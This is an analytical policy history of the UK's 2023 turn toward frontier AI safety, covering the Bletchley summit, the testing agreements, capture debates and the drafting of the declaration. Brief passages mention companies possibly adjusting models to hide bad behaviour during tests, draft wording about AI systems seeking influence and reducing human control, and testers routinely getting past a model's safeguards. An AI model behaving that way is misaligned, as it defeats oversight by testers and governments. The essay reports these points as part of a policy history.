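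The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote the single sentence and gathered the signatures, with Hinton and Bengio listed first (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). All three of Sunak's visitors signed. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

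Some people watching Westminster had not yet noticed a turn. Just after the statement came out, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch". He was writing about regulation, and the government's approach to it was, and remained, light touch. Others thought the public warnings had worked. A commentary on the legal blog Inforrm said that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The writer was right to hedge, because the commentary inferred his motive from the order of events.

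Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, as he began a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the experts' warning of the previous week, the meeting with the three company heads, and talks among the G7 group of rich democracies in Hiroshima in May. It also included endorsements from five company executives, including Hassabis and Amodei. The summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The government's usual term in March and April had been "foundation models", so by June somebody drafting for No 10 had adopted the language of the AI companies and the researchers who study them.

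This announcement came only eight days after the extinction statement. That was very little time to think of an international summit, agree on it within government, consult the Americans and collect five endorsements, so officials had probably started planning before 30 May. This makes Perrigo's report of an invitation on 24 May more believable than his mistimed declaration would suggest. The statement may still have helped Sunak win support for the idea. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", and announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

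### Which explanation fits the dates?

Public alarm explains the timing of the summit announcement better than it explains the turn itself. The extinction statement cannot explain a meeting that took place six days earlier. The March letter could, since it came before the taskforce, the meeting and the summit, but it also came before everything else that spring, so the timing is weak evidence. "Forced" is also a poor description, because a government under pressure usually gives its critics some of what they ask for, and Sunak offered neither a pause nor a new law. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in an article carried by ITPro Today that the prime minister had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere. That sounds more like a choice made with Britain's international position in mind than a reaction to panic.

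If Sunak first met the company heads on 24 May, it is hard to argue that they persuaded him. The taskforce was already a month old, he apparently raised the risks himself, and the statement naming existential threats went out that same day. An earlier meeting with Altman would make the explanation more plausible. The white paper showed no sign of such a meeting's influence, but slow drafting might explain that. Whether or not they changed his mind, the three men helped Sunak by promising access to their models and giving warnings he could quote to an audience that distrusted regulation.

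Sunak's own inclinations are harder to date. He had taken a business degree at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and had invested in technology companies before entering politics. Dunn thinks he understood the new systems better than most people in Westminster, and ACOBA called him the "driving force" behind the summit. His background helps to explain why he took the subject up personally, when a different prime minister might have sent the company heads to see a junior minister. But it cannot by itself explain a change between March and May, because he had the same background in March, when he had been prime minister for five months and his government published the white paper. His years around Silicon Valley could as easily have made him enthusiastic about AI as worried about it.

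Adviser influence fits the timing best. If advisers had prompted Sunak's concern, he would have come to the May meeting with the risks already on his mind. Perrigo reports that Sunak raised them himself, though the report doesn't show who had brought them to his attention. Work would also have been under way inside government beforehand, as it was on the taskforce. But private advice leaves few traces, which gives this explanation an unfair advantage, since almost any early sign of concern counts in its favour and hardly anything counts against it. The evidence for de Zoete's role is a single retrospective account with doubtful dates, and the April taskforce had other purposes besides safety.

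The four explanations also overlap. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both belong to the safety community, so if their letters alarmed Sunak, the community influenced him from outside government. De Zoete and Clifford came from politics and investment, and the message they helped to bring into No 10 came largely from company executives. The dates are consistent with advisers warning Sunak, who was comfortable with technology, in April or May, and the public statements then giving him a good reason to act quickly. It is least certain who reached him first. If Altman played him that fake recording before 29 March, a company head reached him before the letters and possibly before the advisers.

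## Did the AI companies or independent safety advocates have more influence?

Britain's later policy is another source of evidence about influence, since the order of events in spring 2023 does not show who alarmed Sunak first. AI companies and independent safety advocates both warned of catastrophe that year, but they wanted partly different things from Britain. If the government did something that only one group wanted, that is evidence of that group's influence. If both wanted it, the result does not show which of them mattered more.

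### Shared people and shared money

The two groups overlapped so much that this comparison is rough. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same extinction statement as the academics, and Leung and Irving had both worked at AI companies before they joined the institute. But people who leave a company do not necessarily continue to promote its interests. Emran Mian, the official in charge of digital technology at Donelan's department, told MPs six days after the summit that such people were applying because they accepted that the industry should not be "marking its own homework" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

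Hogarth's investments also linked him to both AI companies and safety advocates. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a committee report, noted that he and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses in the field he was going to lead. The department said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee complained that there was no deadline for confirming this publicly. It was reassured after speaking to Hogarth and the department's top civil servant, and it saw "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. The investments don't clearly place him on either side. He had invested in Anthropic, but the committee's examples also included a listing for Conjecture, a safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, is one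 of the most outspoken people on extinction risk.

### What each side asked for

Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that all the major AI companies were pushing for some regulation in June 2023, though they had not settled how much or who should bear the burden. In May, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation was essential and suggested requiring developers to get a licence to build or release the most capable models. Meta was less keen. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained about the summit's focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI."

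Advocates made a wider range of proposals. The March pause letter also called for new regulators and a system of outside audits and certification. Others made requests that a small team of officials could meet. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary that collects such proposals, records that the newsletter Navigating AI Risks advised the taskforce in July to work on risk assessment methods, demonstrate current dangers and assess the best existing models.

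The table compares these wishes with what Britain had done by the end of 2024. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its weights.

| Subject | AI companies | Safety advocates | What Britain did | Whose influence it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Offered early access but refused to hand over weights | Wanted outsiders to test models before release | Took voluntary access without weights | Companies', on the terms |
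| Government testers | Had little reason to ask for them, but praised them | Wanted them | Hired its own technical staff | Advocates' |
| Company safety policies | Published them when ministers asked | Wanted them public | Asked for them and issued its own guidance | Advocates', weakly |
| Licensing | Divided, with OpenAI in favour | Wanted outside approval of some kind | Nothing | Neither side's |
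| Binding law | Called for some regulation | Wanted it | Nothing | Unclear |
| A pause | Opposed it | Divided | Nothing | Companies', weakly |
| Open-weight models | Divided | Worried, with no agreed remedy | No restrictions | Makers of open models' |

### Reading the comparison

The government's technical staff are the best evidence of the advocates' influence. The UK AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). A company that wanted the lightest possible oversight would have preferred a committee that read its reports, because officials who can test a model themselves are harder to mislead.

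The case Clifford made to MPs for such a body was close to what safety researchers had been saying. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly internally. Clifford expected commercial pressure to shorten such periods, because each month of testing delays a product's release. He added that private firms do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. Advocates cannot take all the credit for that last point, since GCHQ would probably have made it without their help. Their July advice cannot have prompted the promise of access either, because Sunak had announced that promise on 12 June. But Mian said that before the summit officials had relied on the technical expertise of a small set of organisations, some of them very small.

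The published safety policies are weaker evidence. The companies released them on 27 October after a request from Donelan, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). On the same day the government set out processes it thought frontier companies should follow. Advocates wanted the policies published, and ministers achieved this by asking. But the companies gave up little by publishing them, and Anthropic had already published its own policy in September.

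OpenAI and many advocates publicly supported some form of licensing or binding law, but Britain adopted neither. A Commons committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of the November 2023 King's Speech, the yearly list of planned laws. Mian said this was because ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked powers. In December, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, Donelan again ruled out a bill for that session. *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, in the trade publication ITPro, presented business as having lost the argument, although firms that buy AI want different things from firms that build it. If leading developers and advocates both wanted law and neither got it, the simplest explanation is that ministers, who had preferred light regulation since the March white paper, decided for themselves. The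 companies may also have been less enthusiastic in private than in public, and their later behaviour makes this more plausible.

The AI companies were divided over open-weight models, and Meta and the French company Mistral, which favoured open models, got more of what they wanted than Google, Microsoft and the safety advocates did. Google and Microsoft told the Lords committee that powerful open models posed serious security risks and needed more guardrails. Both companies mainly sold closed models, so the argument suited them. Safety advocates had a similar worry for a different reason. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) acknowledged that open models helped transparency and research, but warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said he would be "very much in favour" of open models if he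 could freeze them at their current abilities, but he feared what the next generation might enable malicious users to do. Even so, the government imposed no restriction. By May 2024 Sunak was backing open source, according to OpenUK (2024), which campaigns for it.

The advocates' influence therefore shows most in what the government built, and the companies' influence in the conditions it had to work under. The history of the testing agreement shows those conditions in detail.

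### The promise on testing

On 2 November 2023 Sunak announced that AI companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. According to Clifford, the organisers invited nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine agreed. Ten national governments and the European Union took part, but China did not.

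The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was looser than the announcement. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine companies were American, so this wording gave Britain no special claim to examine their models. No company promised to give the British institute a particular model by a particular date.

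A UK government press release presented the deal as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies. Clifford told MPs that the companies would work with governments, including security agencies, before releasing their next generation of models, which he expected in 2024. He also said that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote only that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", without saying when.

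The government and the companies had been arguing about access since June, when a small Downing Street team had to find out what "early or priority access" meant. TIME reports that the government asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would soon have demanded them too, and relations grew strained. Officials dropped the request after realising they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. By November Clifford was telling MPs, accurately, that Britain was not seeking weights "at this stage" because its tests did not require them, but he did not mention that the companies had refused to provide them.

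The government did better on secrecy. If a company could watch the tests on its own computers, it might adjust a model to hide bad behaviour and pass them. The companies therefore agreed to keep no logs and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would enter no classified information. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with one kind could do so with the other. The companies had no obvious commercial reason to give up logs, so the officials seem to have won that concession by pressing for it.

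### How far the companies kept it

Friction between the companies and the government was public by February 2024. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the companies were urging Britain to hurry. They wanted to know how long the tests would last and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, the government replied that it would share its findings where appropriate and expected developers to act on any risks before launch. DeepMind said it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

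On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had seen the models developers were about to release, and whether the companies had changed any of them at its request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), she replied that the institute was testing models before and after release, but would not say which ones because that was "highly commercially sensitive information".

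Politico reported the same month that most of the leading companies had not kept the promise. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary of the investigation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and only DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without such a test. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. The Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement and had reason to be critical of the companies, but later reporting supports its claim about DeepMind. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said it found no significant new risks.

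Anthropic did not keep the promise as Clifford had described it to MPs, but it arguably did not break the written statement, which gave Britain no right to see an American model. The Commons committee took the broader view of the promise. Computer Weekly reported in May that the committee was "concerned" and had said that a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models tested, summarise the findings and say whether any developer had made changes.

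Access improved in the second half of the year. Anthropic let the institute examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it, and OpenAI did the same with its o1 model. By November the institute had tested 16 models, as Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported. Officials said they wanted to work with more companies and that the legislation Labour had promised would make this easier. (Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government in July.)

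TIME could name only three models that the institute had tested before their launch. They came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three developers that had promised access in June 2023. On the last day of the summit, Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that Sunak did not explain how, if at all, the new agreement differed from the old one. Bletchley added six companies as signatories, but TIME reported no test of any of their models before release.

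It is also unclear what the tests changed. The institute often kept its results private and did not say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. In January 2026 the government was still refusing to discuss which models it tested. Some findings did come out, including a report by British and American testers that people could "routinely" get round the safeguards in a version of Claude. The finding was embarrassing for a company whose cooperation the institute needs.

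### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when businesses shape the rules meant to govern them in their own favour. The Lords committee said this could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a narrow group of private experts and come to think like them. In February 2024 the committee called the risk "real and growing". It recommended that the department train its staff better, measure how new policies affect competition and have outsiders challenge its decisions. According to Computer Weekly, in May the government responded to concerns about capture by pointing to new powers for the competition regulator and to a rule that researchers joining the institute must declare conflicts of interest.

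Critics made several accusations under this name. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned the committee that large AI businesses might use speculative risks to set up a "government-protected cartel". The firm had its own interest, since it invests in AI start-ups that new rules could burden. The accusation is wrong about Britain, because by the end of 2024 the government had created no licence or other rule that kept a rival out of the market.

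Others said that talk of extinction drew attention away from rules that would have cost the companies money. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Von Thun argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* that governments should legislate rather than let large technology firms take the lead. The AI Now Institute later wrote that concern about existential risk had tied governments more closely to the industry, because most of the safety work was voluntary and relied on company expertise. Its examples are the American AI safety institute's agreements with Anthropic and the testing company Scale AI, but its criticism also covers the British institute.

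The best reply is that the companies later resisted scrutiny they had accepted in 2023. Fifteen months after Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made the largest developers document and review their most advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support. If the companies had wanted safety rules to entrench themselves, they would have had less reason to fight this one. Their resistance suggests that the warnings of 2023 had created expectations the companies could not fully control. Clegg's complaint about the summit also makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole designed the agenda.

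AI Now reads the same reversal as proof that the companies never meant what they said. On that reading, they welcomed voluntary tests because these made legislation seem less urgent, and they fought legislation as soon as it looked likely. This fits the British record quite well, though it doesn't show that companies invented the concern with frontier risk or wanted officials to be able to test their models in secret. It does suggest that they could limit how far the government went, even if officials distrusted them, because the institute had no legal power to demand anything. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and lose access. Irving said such a relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

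### Which outsiders were heard?

At Bletchley, a company head could raise the idea of a pause in AI development more easily than the people campaigning for one. Pause AI campaigners spent the first day of the summit outside the front gate with banners. One of them, Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo that polls increasingly showed public support for slowing AI down. People with similar fears but different demands were inside, including Leahy, who praised the discussions as groundwork for policy. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at CLTR, also attended and found that delegates still disagreed about what to do with open models. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Inflection AI, rejected a pause but said the industry would have to consider one seriously within about five years.

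People who worried about existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, attended the summit but doubted the value of being there. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why the civil society groups present were mostly American and British. She said most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Kak thought the organisers had added more immediate dangers to the agenda late on, and she welcomed the change.

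Mian told MPs that press reports had "massively oversold" the division between the two camps. The organisers had consulted the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, and had published a list of the civil society groups that attended. Clifford said that at one roundtable the institute's staff had shown a chatbot giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Such bias was plainly on the agenda, but when Greg Clark pressed the two men on what the government was doing about it, their answer had little substance. Britain had a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms, but it was voluntary, the March white paper had not mentioned it, and it had produced six reports in more than a year.

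## How far does British national interest explain the summit?

Britain had reasons to hold an AI summit in 2023 even if no company or safety researcher had wanted one. It had left the European Union three years earlier, and ministers were looking for subjects on which it could still lead. It had a strong AI industry for a country of its size. Sunak had to call an election by January 2025 and had little time left to establish a legacy. If these reasons were enough to produce a summit, the people who feared advanced AI may have determined only its theme.

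### The case for national interest

The government itself stressed the national interest. In its press release of 7 June announcing the summit, it said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. It ranked the country third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and said the industry contributed £3.7 billion and 50,000 jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before, and DeepMind already had its headquarters there. Palantir, an American data company, also named Britain as its European base for AI development on 7 June.

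Sunak repeated the point about Brexit at the White House a day later, according to the transcript in Biden's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). He said people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU, and part of his answer was Britain's new freedom to regulate technologies like AI. A BBC journalist then asked whether that day's economic agreement with the United States meant he had failed to get the full trade deal his party had promised. A summit that the American president supported was useful to a prime minister facing such questions.

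Sunak (2023) was most explicit about the national interest on 12 June, when he said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He presented this as part of making Britain the best country in the world for technology firms, and said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". In October he added that a reputation for safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

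Some people doubted that a mid-sized country could achieve much. "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," Sunak replied, according to The Independent. But British AI firms attracted only $4.4 billion in investment in 2022, less than a third of the Chinese total and under a tenth of the American one, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

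A wish for a legacy is a more plausible selfish motive for Sunak than electoral need, because it doesn't depend on voters noticing the summit. In GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, an analyst said that the Conservatives had "truly dire polling numbers" and that Sunak needed the summit to project success at home. But Gill (2023), in the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, thought the event unlikely to win many votes. He suggested that Sunak might see it as his best chance of a lasting legacy, and perhaps as a welcome distraction from domestic problems. He also thought people should believe Sunak when he said the subject mattered.

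After the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that it had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones". He wrote that a post-Brexit government would naturally want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules, but that this alternative would carry less weight because Britain was outside the larger trading bloc. He also thought that British influence over AI might already have peaked, and that other countries had humoured Britain's ambitions as much as embraced them.

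Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, was warmer. He attended the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He saw "no obvious downsides" for Britain in leading on AI safety, and called the summit something of a coup for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have bet on other countries allowing it. Both men thought hosting was good for Britain, but Martin thought Sunak's message had faltered on how to talk about existential risk and the benefits of AI at the same time.

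### Competition for the lead

Britain's allies wanted to lead too. Under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 countries, including Britain, had been working on AI since their Hiroshima summit in May. On 30 October, two days before delegates met at Bletchley, G7 leaders endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (G7, 2023). The EU was close to finishing its AI Act, which would regulate uses of AI. Brennan, writing in the start-up publication Sifted, judged that the EU had made the most progress towards regulation.

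The Americans were the most serious rivals. On 21 July seven companies promised the US government they would test their systems before release for dangers including biological and cyber threats, partly with independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 countries that officials had consulted, including Britain, and says the promises should support Sunak's summit.

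President Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national security. Companies training a model that posed a serious risk to security or public health would have to notify the government and share their safety test results, according to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whereas Britain could only ask companies to do so.

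Two days later, and less than a week after Sunak had promised the "world's first" AI safety institute, the Americans announced their own. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the American body would have a wider remit, including watermarks for AI-generated content and discrimination by algorithms, and would work with Britain's planned institute. Kamala Harris spoke about American policy at the US embassy in London, away from the summit. If an old man lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, was that not "existential for him"? She also said American policies should be a model for the world (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

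Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". A British official replied that Washington had told London about its institute months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the event. Martin suggested instead that Britain's summit had acted as a "forcing function" on the Americans. The dates are only partly consistent with this. On 21 July, about six weeks after Sunak announced his summit, the White House said it was drafting an order, and by then it had been meeting the AI companies for months. The summit may well have given the Americans a deadline, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea.

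Rivalry of this kind helps to explain Sunak's haste. After he announced the summit, GovAI held a small expert workshop, without government involvement, on what the summit should achieve. Garfinkel and Heim noted in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the government had still not shared any detailed aims. If its main aim had been to solve a particular problem, it would probably have worked out what it wanted from other countries before inviting them. The haste makes more sense if the government wanted to host the first summit, because it had to act before somebody else claimed it.

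### The invitation to China

Downing Street first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", but by the autumn it had invited China. Safety advocates had pressed for this. Several people at GovAI's workshop called the summit a "fleeting opportunity", because bodies such as the G7 exclude China and China would be less likely to accept rules it had not helped to write. One participant disagreed and thought Chinese delegates would make the meeting less productive. In August The National (2023) quoted Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Britain and its allies should join forces with China on AI instead of competing.

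National interest also favoured inviting China. With several G7 leaders expected to stay away, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that Chinese participation would help Britain assert itself in global AI governance. Sunak argued that no AI strategy could be serious without trying to engage all the leading AI powers, a conclusion he could have reached without GovAI's help.

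Sunak's invitation to China drew criticism mostly from his own party. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September, a week after the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* (HuffPost UK) reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider. Sunak had some support from Labour, whose frontbencher Darren Jones wrote for UKTN (2023) that China "ought to be" there. The row did little lasting damage, and Gill thought Sunak had withstood it.

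The diplomatic harm from inviting China is harder to measure. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short news summary, mentions resistance from Japan, the United States and the EU but gives no details. In mid-September the law firm Akin Gump, in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), relayed reports that the French president and the Canadian prime minister would attend, but Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader besides Rishi Sunak at Bletchley. GovAI's workshop had warned that China's presence might put others off, but Bloomberg did not link the absences to China.

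The Chinese delegation's presence was also awkward for the organisers. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, joined the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, but nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). When Sunak announced the agreement on testing models, he credited "like-minded governments", a phrase Downing Street had once used for the whole summit.

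In return Britain got China's signature on the joint declaration, which no G7 meeting could have obtained. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that the premier, Li Qiang, had called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI. Bletchley may have encouraged this concern but did not start it. Prominent Chinese academics had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and President Xi Jinping launched his own initiative on AI governance two weeks before the summit.

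### Would another subject have served Britain as well?

National interest explains well why Britain held a summit. Hosting one gave Britain, which was outside the EU, an international role and brought its prime minister attention, whatever the delegates discussed. National interest explains the choice of AI nearly as well. Sunak also spoke in June about quantum computing, synthetic biology and semiconductors, but AI was the technology that voters and other governments were talking about after ChatGPT's release, and he could claim that Britain ranked third in the world in AI.

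National interest does much less to explain why the summit was about frontier risk. A summit on trade in AI, or on how hospitals and businesses could adopt it, would also have brought foreign ministers and investors to Britain. Such a summit would have suited Sunak better in some ways. At the White House in June he praised an American venture capitalist's new essay on the benefits of AI, and in October he called a speech about AI's opportunities "the easy speech" and the one he really wanted to give. Gill thought Sunak would have counted it as a clear win when television coverage of Bletchley dwelt on driverless cars and cures for cancer. A summit about opportunities could have produced that coverage without newspapers also quoting the prime minister on nuclear war.

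Defenders of the national-interest explanation can reply that other governments had already taken the other subjects. The EU was writing a law and the G7 a code of conduct. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recalled early criticism that Britain was adding to "an already crowded landscape", but described its focus on frontier risk as distinct. Joe White, the technology envoy, had given the same reason for Sunak's choice. Other countries also had reason to help with frontier safety, since governments compete for AI investment but have less reason to compete over preventing a catastrophe. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, acknowledged the competition for investment when she said at the summit that "we will compete as nations".

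The focus on safety also made it possible to invite China. Viscount Camrose told City AM (*UK minister*) that the summit would not cover innovation, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies", and that it was about "the safety of our species". He could hardly have said the same of a summit on trade. But in June Downing Street had described the summit as a gathering of like-minded countries, so the hope of attracting China was probably not why Britain chose safety as the subject.

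Britain did not have frontier AI risk to itself for long either. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the commitments American companies made in July explicitly covered frontier models. This suggests that Washington would have taken up frontier risk soon even without Bletchley. It does not count against Sunak's reasoning in June, because Britain had claimed the subject six weeks before the commitments.

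Britain had other openings. No country had yet held a summit on what AI would do to jobs, for example. The government had also arranged for the foreign secretary to convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July, and could have built on that.

More importantly, leading on a subject that no other country has claimed is worthwhile only if other people take it seriously. Existential risk from AI was at least as unclaimed in 2022, and no minister proposed a summit on it. ChatGPT and the extinction statement both came out before Sunak proposed one in 2023. When a reporter at the White House raised the statement, Sunak said it had reminded leaders that "we do need to work urgently". His government was also courting OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and taking up their warnings was one way to please them. National interest probably made frontier risk attractive to Sunak after the companies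 and the safety community had made it respectable, but it would not have led him to the subject without them.

### What the security services wanted

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the exception, because the security services had their own reasons to worry about them, which didn't depend on any view about superintelligence. *Rishi Sunak warns of ‘new dangers and new fears’* reported that the government's analysis, published in October and including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, warned that AI could "enhance" terrorists' propaganda, weapons development and planning of attacks. Sunak argued, much as Clifford later did to MPs, that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. By mid-September Akin Gump already expected the summit to concentrate on biological threats.

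American policy seems to support this. The executive order and the company commitments both singled out biological and cyber risks, so a government with large security services may focus on these risks whoever else advises it. But the two cases are not independent, since the White House had been listening to the same companies as Downing Street since May.

Martin's essay for the Blavatnik School of Government gives some idea of what the services might have chosen by themselves. He calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who sees AI as a useful technology with separate, manageable problems. He writes that for such a person there is "no single such thing as AI safety", because protecting jobs and keeping military systems under human control require quite different work. He compares the warnings about extinction with governments' earlier fear of a "Cyber 9/11", which in his view drew effort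 away from the flawed software that thieves and spies were exploiting every day.

Martin had left government by then and spoke for himself. If his former colleagues broadly agreed with him, they would have welcomed a body that tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but seen little value in a summit that discussed losing control of superintelligent machines. Security and national advantage explain that part of the agenda least well, and safety researchers had been urging governments to address it for a decade.

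It is also unclear when the services influenced Sunak. Their published assessment appeared more than four months after he had announced a summit that would cover frontier systems. They may have briefed him privately in the spring, but such briefings are secret, and neither he nor Martin has described one.

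## Who shaped the wording of the Bletchley Declaration?

Private briefings leave few records, so the safety community's influence is easier to trace through drafts of the declaration. British officials published their aims for the summit in September 2023, circulated a draft declaration in mid-October and finished it nine days later. The differences between these texts show which of the community's ideas other governments were willing to sign up to.

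### What Britain asked for

The UK government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September, beginning with a shared understanding of frontier risk. Three weeks later, the government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), narrowed the focus to misuse and loss of control. It defined AI safety broadly, as preventing harm of any kind from AI, but set most of those harms aside. It described misinformation, bias and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes". Clifford later assured MPs that bias counted as a safety risk, which fits the document's definition better than its stated focus.

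The officials said their definition of frontier AI built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". One of the corporate definitions was clearly that of an industry body four AI companies had launched in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes the body's definition of frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this left existing models out of governance. The British definition uses nearly the same words but covers models that "match or exceed" the best models of the day, so it included GPT-4. This definition went into the Declaration almost unchanged.

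Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began taking these aims to other governments and to AI companies in early September. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and neither man came from a safety organisation. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three questions were still unsettled after the negotiations and roundtables: whether open-source models are a good thing, how broadly to understand "safety", and what AI means for countries that will use it but cannot afford to build it.

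### From the draft to the final text

Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted its main passages three days later in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October and seem to have done so, because a register entry for the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) lists a "final version of the communiqué" under that date. The EU's member states approved it on 30 October, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023). The delegates who arrived at Bletchley on 1 November therefore endorsed a finished text, and the speeches and protests there came too late to affect it.

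| Subject | British aims, September | Draft, 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Misuse could cause "significant harm, including the loss of life" | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Control | "Loss of control risks" from advanced systems | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
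| Present harms | Best left to other processes | Nothing in the passages Bloomberg quoted | "critically important", with fairness, bias and privacy named |
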